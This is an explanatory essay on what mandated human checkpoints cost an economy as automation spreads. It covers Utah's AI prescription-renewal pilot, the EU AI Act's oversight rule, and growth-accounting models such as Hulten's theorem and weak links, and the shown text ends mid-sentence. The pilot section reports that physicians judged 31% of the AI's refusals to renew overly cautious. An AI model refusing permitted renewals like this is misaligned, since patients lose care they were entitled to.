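# What human oversight requirements cost an automating economy, and where they can last

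## What is a mandated human checkpoint, and why might an economy want to remove it?

A mandated human checkpoint is a point in a process where a law or binding rule requires a person to approve, monitor or be able to stop the work. In the United States, for example, only licensed professionals may prescribe medicine. The European Union will soon require human oversight of AI systems that assess borrowers or job applicants. When only people could do such work, requiring a person added no cost. Machines can now do more of it alone, so the rules have begun to add costs, some of which may fall on industries far removed from the one with the checkpoint. No published study appears to rank oversight rules by what they cost a whole economy. Any ranking has to combine economic measurements, such as which industries supply which, with inference from growth theory, law and past cases.

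### A prescription renewal in Utah

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October 2025 Utah agreed not to enforce some of those rules against Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials call the arrangement the first state-approved programme to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

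The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) describes how the software renews a prescription. A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks them against a national prescription database. It then takes a medical history covering whether the drug still works, new side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue lab tests. It applies clinical guidelines and, if renewal looks appropriate, sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

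Software can do all of that without a doctor, but for the first 250 patients the agreement requires a Utah-licensed physician to review each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing every renewal. Even so, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that "the AI is still doing all the work".

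In the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Where the reviewer wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 31% of the software's refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's own doctors produced these figures from a small sample, so they are weak evidence about safety, though better evidence that the doctor's signature now changes the outcome in only a small share of cases.

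The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) thinks that share is worth protecting. In its letter, the board argues that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated therapy for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused on the grounds that a physician still reviewed every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), although the pilot is designed to phase out that review.

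### Five kinds of checkpoint

"Human oversight" covers rules with very different costs. A rule's cost depends mostly on whether the work has to wait for a person and whether twice as much work needs twice as many people.

Under *approval of every item*, nothing goes out until a person approves it. Utah's opening phase works this way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls such a person a "gate", because the process produces no decision without them. A compulsory signature counts as a gate even if it has become routine.

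In a *sampled audit*, a reviewer checks some of the work after it is finished, and any correction affects how the system behaves in future. If each review takes the same time, checking 5–10% of renewals needs at most a tenth of the physician hours that full approval does. Utah's middle phase falls between the two, because doctors still review every case, but only after the patient has collected the pills. This phase keeps the checkpoint's full labour cost but removes the delay.

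A *standing operator* watches the work as it happens and can step in, like a driver in the cab of a train that could drive itself. The train can move without the driver's consent, but the railway needs a driver on every shift, even when the line has little traffic.

The *power to stop* is a lighter requirement. Someone must have the authority and means to halt or override the system, but may be responsible for many systems at once and respond only to alarms. Baum and Laux call both this person and a standing operator a "switch", because the process runs by default and the human can redirect it.

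Some rules go further than any of these and create *decisions reserved to humans*, where a machine may gather the facts but a person has to make the choice. In the Utah pilot, new prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled drugs all stay with clinicians, and the medical board maintains that refills are also "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". An interview study, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), describes a defence project in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, regardless of what the technology can do. Some states are writing into statute the assumption that a licence-holder is human. The law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that since January 2026 Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

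In practice, it can be hard to tell a decision reserved for a person from one that requires a person's signature. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which Baum and Laux observe many readers take to require a human checkpoint. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender may therefore struggle to tell which step of a loan needs a person.

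Engineers more often speak of a person being in, on or over "the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a person "in the loop" as approving each decision, "on the loop" as monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" as setting objectives and reviewing overall results. "On the loop" covers both a full-time operator and someone on call, and an employer pays very different amounts for the two.

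### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains a general oversight rule for systems that it classes as high-risk, among them systems used in hiring, credit assessment, education and the courts. Lawmakers have postponed these obligations, to December 2027 for that group. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

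- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The companion provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

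For most systems, then, Article 14 requires the power to stop and enough monitoring to make that power useful, but not approval of every item. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

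Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the article requires a human who is able to override the machine, so having a person present who cannot in fact overturn its output doesn't satisfy the law. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in strict rules, but Baum and Laux, who don't share that interest, also conclude that the overseer must be truly prepared as well as in the right position.

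*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control, which an exhausted person lacks, and the motivation to do the job properly. An employer can grant the power in a memo, but the other three take training, time and tolerable work. Bauer points out that regulators can readily see only the procedure, meaning that someone holds the post and has attended the course. An organisation can therefore meet the letter of the rule cheaply with *nominal oversight*, a check performed on paper that no longer changes outcomes. Anyone estimating the cost of Article 14 has to specify whether the estimate is for effective or nominal oversight.

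### Some economic vocabulary

A hypothetical economy with three *sectors*, or groups of firms that make similar things, shows how a rule about train drivers could affect people who never take a train. Power stations sell electricity to a railway and to furniture factories. The railway sells all its freight services to the factories, which sell furniture to households. Electricity and freight are *intermediate inputs* because other firms use them up in making something else. The figures are invented.

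| Sector | Total sales | Bought from other sectors | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Rail freight | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Furniture | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Whole economy | 150 | 50 | 100 |

*GDP* is the last column's total, 100, which is also what households spend on furniture. *Total sales* come to 150, because the price of a chair includes the freight, and the price of the freight includes the electricity that moved the train. Total sales also exceed GDP in real economies, and the difference reflects how much firms buy from one another.

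*Productivity* is the output a sector gets from a given quantity of inputs. If the railway carries the same load with fewer workers and less power, its productivity has risen.

Two inputs are *substitutes* when more of one can readily make up for less of the other, as lorries can for trains on many routes. They are *complements* when it can't, just as extra electricity in a chair factory can't make up for a lack of transport to the shop. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is below one for complements.

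Complements create *bottlenecks*, steps whose slow pace limits everything that depends on them. Suppose the law requires a driver on every train, drivers are scarce, and the railway can move only 100 chairs a day. Robots then let the factories build 200 a day, and the power stations can supply enough electricity. Households still get 100, and they gain nothing from the improvements in the factories and power stations until the trains can carry more. This is an extreme case because it assumes there are no lorries. If lorries were available, more chairs would arrive, at a higher delivery cost, and the driver requirement would do less damage.

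### When a checkpoint starts to cost something

A checkpoint adds no cost until a machine could do the step more cheaply or faster. Before then, a firm would use a person anyway, so the rule doesn't change what it does.

Prescribing is a good example. The traditional rule required the prescriber to be a doctor and took for granted that the doctor would be human. Requiring a doctor had a cost long before AI, since other trained people could do some of the work, and Utah has in recent years extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others. The need for a human added no cost until software could assess a prescription renewal.

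By late 2026 that second restriction matters in many kinds of work. AI agents, programs that plan a task and use other software to complete it, carry out long sequences of steps without direct human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that agents act and produce outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and warns that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. Many agents do stop to ask permission, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* seems to overstate the problem when it calls approval of each action in a long task impossible by construction. But an agent that pauses at every step for a human answer works at roughly the human's pace, and so loses the speed that was much of the reason for using it.

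The condition can be put more exactly. For one item of work, let *h* be the cost of the person's time, *d* the cost of waiting for that person, *m* the cost of having a machine do the step instead, and *b* the extra losses that the person prevents. Removing the person pays when

*h* + *d* > *m* + *b*.

Once that holds, the checkpoint prevents a real productivity gain from automation, called the *blocked gain*.

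In Utah, Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, according to its agreement with the state, and $4 for an AI renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The $35 difference is only a rough guide to the blocked gain, because a visit can cover more than a refill, and the $4 price, charged while the company's doctors were still checking every renewal, may not have covered the cost. Waiting could matter more than either fee. Medical Economics quotes the example of a patient whose blood pressure medicine runs out weeks before the next available appointment, and who may skip doses and face a higher risk of stroke. About three months after launch, the state wrote on its status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, so the blocked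 gain was still unmeasured even in this small, closely watched case.

Most of the trouble comes from *b*, which the firm and the public count differently. Suppose a doctor's check and the wait for it cost a company $8 per renewal, a machine can do the same step for 50 cents, and the check prevents $10 of harm on average, of which the company would have to pay $1. If the company drops the doctor, it gains $6.50 per renewal, but society as a whole, including the company, loses $2.50. With other numbers, the company and the public would both gain, and keeping the rule would be wasteful.

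A firm's wish to remove a checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the checkpoint is harmful, but good evidence that the rule will come under pressure. Utah already has about 40 further pilot proposals to evaluate, according to the slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. An assessment of any such rule should ask what it costs everyone, including people who never encounter the checkpoint, and who will try to remove it.

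## How does a rule in one sector become a cost to the whole economy?

Adding up what a rule about train drivers costs everyone, including people who only buy furniture, might seem to require a full map of which industries buy from which, known as the *production network*. For small changes, total sales are enough. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that a small percentage change in one sector's productivity changes GDP by that percentage multiplied by the sector's total sales as a share of GDP. When several sectors change at once, the effects add up:

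Δ log GDP ≈ Σ *D*ᵢ × Δ log *Z*ᵢ

Here *Z*ᵢ is the productivity of sector *i*, and *D*ᵢ is the sector's sales divided by GDP. This ratio is called the *Domar weight* after Evsey Domar, who proposed this way of adding up productivity in 1961. A small change in a logarithm is almost the same as a percentage change. So if the economy's labour and capital stay fixed and a sector with sales worth 40% of GDP becomes 2% less productive, GDP falls by about 0.8%.

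A rule that raises the cost of every unit by 2%, at unchanged wages and input prices, works like a 2% fall in productivity. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026), in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?*, make the same kind of conversion for the recent rises in US tariffs and in the price of imported oil. The arithmetic also applies when a mandated human checkpoint keeps out a cheaper machine. The 2% is then a gain the rule blocks, and GDP ends up 0.8% lower than it would otherwise have been. The 2% should be net of any losses the person prevents within the sector, such as damaged freight. Harm to outsiders often doesn't show up in GDP and needs separate accounting.

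Each sector is weighted by its sales, even though value added is what sums to GDP, because value added leaves out purchased inputs. A railway that gets 2% less freight out of everything it uses wastes 2% of its fuel and spare parts as well as 2% of its drivers' time. Hulten also explains why the weights can sum to more than one. When a sector becomes more productive, some of its extra output goes to other firms as inputs. Those firms then produce more, and some of that output becomes inputs in turn.

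Surprisingly, the formula contains nothing about who buys from whom. *Hulten's Theorem* (Mukoyama, 2021) shows why in a two-page proof. In a competitive economy without distortions, the market already puts labour and materials to their best uses, so moving a little of either to another use gains nothing. If the railway becomes 2% less productive, the economy loses 2% of the railway's output, valued at its market price. Firms will change what they buy, but this recovers only a small part of the loss because their purchases were already the best available. Dividing the value of the lost output by GDP gives the Domar weight times 2%.

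### A worked example

Suppose an economy has three sectors: freight, hairdressing and manufacturing. Freight and hairdressing have the same value added. Freight firms sell only to manufacturers, and hairdressers sell only to households. Each row of the table gives a sector's sales, and all the figures are invented.

| Seller | To freight | To hairdressing | To manufacturing | To households | Total sales |
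|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Hairdressing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Manufacturing | 20 | 5 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Value added | 20 | 20 | 60 | | GDP: 100 |

The last column follows from what households buy and from each sector's recipe. For every 1 of sales, manufacturers buy 0.4 of freight, freight firms buy 0.5 of manufactured goods such as fuel and parts, and hairdressers buy 0.2 of manufactured goods. Put these numbers in a matrix **A**, households' purchases in a list **f** and total sales in a list **x**. Everything sold goes either to firms or to households, so

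**x** = **Ax** + **f**, and therefore **x** = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹**f**,

where **I** is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. Economists call (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ the *Leontief inverse*, after Wassily Leontief, who founded this kind of analysis in the 1930s. It equals **I** + **A** + **A**² + …, which adds the goods households buy, the inputs needed to make those goods, the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on.

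With three sectors the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Hairdressing sales are 25. Freight sales are 0.4 times manufacturing sales. Manufacturers sell 75 to households, 5 to hairdressers and half of freight's sales to freight firms, so manufacturing sales *M* must satisfy

*M* = 75 + 5 + 0.5 × 0.4*M* = 80 + 0.2*M*.

That gives *M* = 100 and freight sales of 40. Adding up the rounds of purchases gives the same *M*, since 80 + 16 + 3.2 + … = 100. Dividing each sector's sales by GDP gives Domar weights of 0.40 for freight, 0.25 for hairdressing and 1.00 for manufacturing, or 1.65 in total.

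If the same rule raises unit costs by 2%, it lowers GDP by 0.40 × 2% = 0.8% when it applies to freight and by 0.25 × 2% = 0.5% when it applies to hairdressing.

Households buy no freight, so their 0.8% loss reaches them through other prices. Freight rates rise by 2% at first. Manufacturers spend 40% of their revenue on freight, so their prices rise by 0.8%. This raises the cost of fuel and parts for freight firms, which raise their rates again. Once prices settle, freight costs 2.5% more than before, manufactured goods cost 1% more, and haircuts cost 0.2% more because hairdressers buy supplies. Households spend three-quarters of their money on manufactured goods and a quarter on haircuts, so their cost of living rises by 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 0.2% = 0.8%.

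The freight firms' own costs rose by 2% of their sales of 40, which is also 0.8. The network passed the cost from freight firms to households and raised some prices more than others, but it didn't increase the total. To a first approximation, then, a rule costs the economy whatever extra resources the regulated sector has to use, and who pays depends on who that sector's customers are.

The rule costs more in freight than in hairdressing because freight has larger sales. A sector's sales equal its value added plus the inputs it buys, and freight buys 20 of inputs while hairdressing buys 5. Selling to firms doesn't add to the cost. If the freight firms sold their 40 directly to households instead, the 2% rule would still cost 0.8.

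The comparison changes again if the rule wastes 2% of each sector's labour. If all value added is wages, each sector loses 2% of 20, or 0.4, so the rules are equally costly. Human checkpoints mostly use up people's time, so starting from the hours a rule takes is safer than assuming a percentage of unit cost.

### Where the multiplier of two comes from

If the same rule raised unit costs by 2% in all three sectors, GDP would fall by 1.65 × 2% = 3.3%. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, studies this kind of economy-wide effect as an explanation for why some countries are so much richer than others. Suppose intermediate inputs make up a share σ of every sector's sales. A 1% rise in productivity everywhere raises output by 1%. This makes inputs more plentiful, which raises output by a further σ%, then σ²%, and so on. The total is

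1 + σ + σ² + … = 1/(1 − σ).

If intermediate inputs account for half of sales, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The Domar weights also sum to 2, because total sales are twice GDP when half of all sales are to other firms. Jones puts the intermediate share at about 47% in the United States and 68% in China around 2000, with an average of 52.6% across 35 countries, so 2 is a reasonable round figure.

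Whether this is real amplification depends on what the percentage measures. Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, calls the magnification "more illusory than real", because a different measure of each sector's productivity can make it disappear. In the example, the freight firms' extra 0.8 is 2% of their sales but 4% of their value added. Multiplying 4% by freight's 20% share of GDP again gives 0.8%, without weights that sum to more than one.

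Jones replies that some burdens do fall on the whole value of output. Thieves who take half of a steel mill's output take the ore and coal in it as well as the value the mill added. If thieves also take half the cars made from the remaining steel, and half the pizzas delivered in those cars, the same steel has in effect been stolen three times. If every firm loses half its output this way and capital is held fixed, GDP falls to a quarter of its former level, compared with half in an economy without intermediate inputs.

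A checkpoint can waste goods or labour. If goods spoil or sit idle while they wait for approval, the loss includes the value of everything that went into them, and similar losses at every stage compound. If each sector must keep 2% of its workers on checks that add nothing, GDP in the example falls by 2%, because the economy has lost 2% of its labour. Doubling that figure to account for the supply links between sectors would count the same hours twice.

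A company also can't escape the cost by buying its suppliers. If the manufacturers in the example took over the freight firms, the freight sales would disappear from the statistics. The merged sector would have sales of 80 and a cost increase of 1%, and GDP would still fall by 0.8%. Jones similarly argues that a carmaker that owns its steel and rubber plants still has to get every part to the right place at the right time.

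### Sectors that supply many others

Real economies have hundreds of industries, but a burden on just one can still noticeably affect total output. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) explain why by studying when random ups and downs in sectors' productivity cancel out. In a balanced economy, where no sector is much more important than the others as a supplier, swings in GDP shrink with the square root of the number of sectors. With 100 times as many sectors, the swings are one-tenth as large. This is true even if every sector buys from every other.

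If one sector supplies all the others, its bad years affect the whole economy, however many sectors the rest is divided into. Acemoglu and colleagues examined 1997 data on 474 US industries and found something closer to this case, in which a small number of industries supplied a disproportionate share of the economy. If the pattern continued at finer levels of detail, having 100 times as many sectors would at most roughly halve the swings in GDP.

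Some of this influence is indirect. In November 2008 Alan Mulally, the chief executive of Ford, asked the US Senate Banking Committee for emergency support for General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's main rivals. He warned that because the three companies shared many suppliers and dealers, the collapse of either rival could disrupt Ford's production within days or even hours. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two economies can have identical patterns of direct supply and still differ greatly in volatility, depending on whether their big suppliers rely on the same firms further up the supply chain.

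A rule is deliberate and lasting, so a result about random swings is little help in estimating its cost, but the formula behind the result is more useful. In the model, a sector's influence on GDP comes from the Leontief inverse and is proportional to the sector's sales. An important supplier has large sales because many firms buy from it, directly or through others. Multiplying its Domar weight (its sales divided by GDP) by a separate score for how "central" it is therefore counts its position twice. Domar weights can still differ enormously between industries, so the same percentage burden can cost far more in one than in another.

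### Human time and rent

In the examples so far, the extra money paid for real resources, such as hours that drivers could have spent producing something else. A rule can also raise prices by making licences scarce. Suppose the freight firms already employ all the drivers they need, and a cap on licences lets those drivers charge 0.8 more for the same work. Customers pay as much as in the earlier examples, but now the drivers receive the 0.8 and can spend it. Economists call this a *rent*, meaning income above what it takes to get someone to do the job.

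The economy as a whole loses only because customers respond to the higher price. If they cut their use of freight by 2%, the loss is roughly ½ × 2% × 2% × 40 = 0.008, a hundredth of the loss from wasting the hours. *Distortions in Production Networks* (Bigio and La’O, 2020) shows that when an economy is close to efficient, small distortions have no first-order effect on productivity, so the productivity loss is tiny. They do have a first-order effect on the *labour wedge*, the gap between what an extra hour of work produces and what that hour is worth to the worker. A rent that makes everything more expensive can therefore lower GDP if people decide to work less.

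Small rents can also build up. Jones notes that when firms at each stage charge a markup over cost, goods sold to households are marked up once, while goods used as inputs are marked up again each time they go into another product. Bigio and La’O estimate that the US production network may have roughly doubled the effect of financial distortions during the 2008–09 crisis, compared with an economy in which firms didn't trade inputs.

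Rents don't always remain simple transfers, either. If a driver's licence brings extra income, people may spend years queueing for one or taking courses they don't need, and the economy loses what they could have produced in that time. *Industrial Policies in Production Networks* (Liu, 2019) models an extreme case in which competition uses up the whole rent. In its leading example, firms borrow to pay suppliers in advance, and the interest only just compensates lenders for monitoring the loans.

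Many checkpoints involve both kinds of cost. A physician's fee for reviewing a prescription renewal pays for a few minutes of the physician's time, and may also include rent that arises because few people are licensed to do the review. Only the payment for time belongs in Hulten's formula, so using the whole fee will overstate what the economy would gain by dropping the review, although patients may care just as much about the part that is rent.

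### Taxes and market power

Real economies have taxes, monopolies and expensive credit, so an industry's sales are an imperfect measure of what its output is worth. Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, extend Hulten's approach to such economies. They split the effect of a change into its direct effect on technology and the effect of moving resources between firms. The economy loses more than the direct cost of a checkpoint if the checkpoint drives workers out of an industry that high markups had kept too small, and less if subsidies had made the industry too large.

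These corrections could be substantial. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that removing the misallocation caused by markups would raise US productivity by about 15%, whereas a well-known 1954 estimate by Arnold Harberger put the cost of monopoly at 0.1%. Baqaee and Farhi warn that their data are imperfect and that many values had to be imputed, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But even if the true gain were a fraction of their estimate, it would be unsafe to assume that the economy starts out efficient.

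Liu's work suggests that sales are most likely to mislead near the start of a supply chain. Suppose iron goes into machines, machines go into textiles, and financing adds 10% to the cost of every purchase of inputs. If each buyer sticks to a fixed budget that includes the financing, textile firms spend about 9% less on machines than they would without the charge. Machine makers receive fewer orders and also face the charge themselves, so spending on iron is about 17% lower. The shortfall grows towards the start of the chain, even though iron producers face no charge themselves.

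Liu measures this by dividing a sector's *influence* by its Domar weight. Influence is the effect on total output of giving the sector slightly more resources. In an efficient economy, the ratio is one for every sector. With market imperfections it still averages one, but it tends to be higher for *upstream* sectors, which supply many others and buy little from them. Liu designed the ratio to judge subsidies, but a checkpoint that uses up resources acts much like a subsidy in reverse. This suggests that Domar weights understate the cost of checkpoints in upstream sectors and overstate it elsewhere.

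The imperfections are hard to measure, but the ratios may not depend much on their exact sizes. Liu estimated the imperfections in several ways for South Korea in the 1970s and for modern China, and also simulated them at random, and the resulting ratios were almost perfectly correlated. The ratios are this stable because both economies have production networks with a clear order from upstream to downstream, so the finding may not apply to economies without that order.

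### The limits of the theorem

Besides competitive markets, Hulten assumes *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling all of a sector's inputs doubles its output. Some checkpoints don't fit this assumption. For example, a rule that requires one operator per shift costs half as much per tonne when the line carries twice the freight, so the percentage used in the formula depends on how busy the line is.

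The theorem also assumes that the amount of labour in use is fixed. If a railway no longer needs a driver, the economy gains what that person goes on to produce in another job. If the driver would otherwise be unemployed for a long time, keeping them in the cab costs the economy less than their wage.

The formula also holds capital fixed, but over several years a less productive economy invests less and ends up with fewer machines and buildings. Jones calculates that letting capital adjust raises the multiplier from two to three. Ho and colleagues find that Domar weights describe the immediate effect of a productivity change in the United States but become less informative over time. They calculate that 93% of the construction industry's weight reflects consumption in later years, through the capital it helps to create, while about 90% of the weight of food and accommodation reflects immediate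 consumption. A lasting rule on builders could therefore do much of its damage after an early evaluation had ended.

The formula is accurate only for small changes, because the weights depend on current prices and spending. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2026) gives the next term in the approximation, which depends on how a sector's weight changes with its productivity. If customers can't easily replace what a sector sells, they spend a larger share of their money on it as it becomes more expensive, so each further percentage-point increase in its costs is more costly to the economy. This correction is usually negligible for a 2% cost increase. But Doctronic's AI renewals are about 90% cheaper than its physician visits, and multiplying a saving that large by a sector's current share of GDP could be badly wrong.

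## Why does the same rule cost more as everything around it is automated?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a product costs 100 to make, of which 95 is for machine work and 5 is for a check that the law requires a person to do. Machine work then falls to a tenth of its original cost, and later to a hundredth, while every unit still needs one check at the same wage. A rival in another country has no such rule and can let its machines do the check, which at first also costs 5.

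| Price of machine work | Machine work | Human check | Total cost | Check's share | Rival's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5% | 100 |
| Ten times cheaper | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 | 34% | 10 |
| A hundred times cheaper | 0.95 | 5 | 5.95 | 84% | 1 |

The rule stays the same and the check always costs 5, but the regulated producer's costs go from equal to the rival's to 1.45 times as high, and then to about six times as high. If machine work became ten times cheaper again, the rival's costs would fall by another 90% and the regulated producer's by only 14%. Better machines can never make the regulated product more than 20 times cheaper than at the start.

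The rise in the check's share is an example of the *Baumol effect*. William Baumol observed in 1967 that activities whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a rising share of spending, and so slow the growth of the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) includes a simulation in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, until people do almost none. Labour still earns about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

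The effect depends on the tasks being complements. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) offers some evidence that they are. It tracks the share of US business income that is a return on computers, which peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on it despite using vastly more.

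The example keeps the checker's wage fixed, so it probably understates the rule's cost. Jones (2026) notes in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are more radiologists now, on higher pay, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. He attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans, which becomes more valuable when machines take over part of the job. If the same happens to people who do required checks, the 5 in the table will rise.

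### Domar weights that move

Hulten's formula becomes inaccurate for large changes because Domar weights move. Baqaee and Farhi worked out the size of the correction in a 2019 paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. For a change in one sector,

Δ log GDP ≈ *D* × Δ log *Z* + ½ × (d*D*/d log *Z*) × (Δ log *Z*)².

The new term follows from Hulten's result that a sector's Domar weight *D* is the slope of log GDP against the sector's log productivity. If the weight changes, so does the slope, which makes the relationship a curve. When sectors are complements, a sector's weight falls as it improves and rises if it stands still while the others improve.

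If the product in the table were the whole economy, machine work would start with a weight of 0.95. In fixed proportions, that weight falls by 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for each unit rise in log *Z*. If machines become ten times more productive, Hulten's formula predicts that the same resources will produce 8.9 times as much. The second term lowers the prediction to 7.9, and the true answer is 6.9. If machines become a hundred times more productive, the three figures are 79, 48 and 17. An analyst who works from today's weights will therefore greatly overestimate the gains from automation with the checkpoint in place, and greatly underestimate the checkpoint's cost. Even the corrected formula fails over changes this large, so the only safe course is to model how tasks combine.

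### A ceiling on output

Growth theorists call a task that acts as a bottleneck a *weak link*. Fixed proportions are the extreme case. Aghion and colleagues use a more flexible production function, which can be written as

*Y* = [Σ *a*ᵢ *X*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *Y* is output, *X*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, the weights *a*ᵢ add up to one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

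An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, because both exponents become −1. Suppose the law keeps 5% of tasks human. Let *M* be the amount of each automated task that machines do and *H* the amount of each reserved task that people do, with both equal to 1 at the start. Then

*Y* = 1 / (0.95/*M* + 0.05/*H*).

As *M* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches *H*/0.05, or 20*H*. If no more workers join the reserved tasks, *H* stays at 1 and output can rise at most 20-fold. Now suppose people did all the work at the start, spread evenly across tasks, and everyone whose job a machine takes moves to the reserved 5%. Each reserved task then has 20 times as many workers, so *H* is 20 and output can rise at most 400-fold.

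| Machine output per automated task | Output if labour stays put | Output if all labour moves | Output if machines do every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 83 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 400 | Unlimited |

In the first row, the rule costs nothing if labour can move, because enough extra people work on the reserved tasks to keep up with the machines. If labour can't move, the same rule already costs almost a third of output. Worker mobility therefore affects when such a rule starts to reduce output as well as how much it eventually costs.

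Licensing restricts this movement. A driver who loses a job to a machine can't start approving prescriptions without retraining, and a cap on licences would keep even a retrained driver out. None of these growth models includes licences, but their effect can be worked out from the formula. The ceiling is proportional to *H*, so doubling either the number of qualified people or the number of cases each can handle raises it from 20 to 40. When machines are 100 times as productive and nobody can move, 84% of all income goes to the reserved tasks. Much of that would be rent for the licence-holders, who would have a strong incentive to keep newcomers out.

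The ceiling of 400 also assumes that the economy starts with no automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in US business by 2023. If people now do the other 19%, moving them all into the last 5% would give each of those tasks about four times as many workers, instead of 20 times as many. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the ceilings in the original example fall from 20 to about 3.6 and from 400 to about 72.

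Jones and Tonetti also derive a formula for the value of removing weak links. If some tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at them, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Unlimited productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by 50%, or by less than 20% if the elasticity is 0.3. By the same formula, removing a human step raises output more as the work around it becomes more productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, removing the check in the opening example would raise output by 5% today, by 53% once machine work was ten times cheaper, and more than sixfold once it was a hundred times cheaper.

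Those gains leave out the harm that the check prevents, which could also grow. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, because breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Even in an economy stuck at 20 times its starting output, citizens might well think a rule that protects them from disaster is worth the lost growth.

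### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

These ceilings are hypothetical, but Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how much US growth has come from automating new tasks. In their model, a firm gives each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper, and both can improve at different rates in different tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They take this figure from a survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and argue that the elasticity between individual tasks can't be higher.

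The data cover the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. All of the data come from official statistics except the share of tasks that machines do. To estimate that share, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, and machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

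They also assume that the tasks firms automate next tend to be those where labour is expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The accounting separates productivity growth into two parts:

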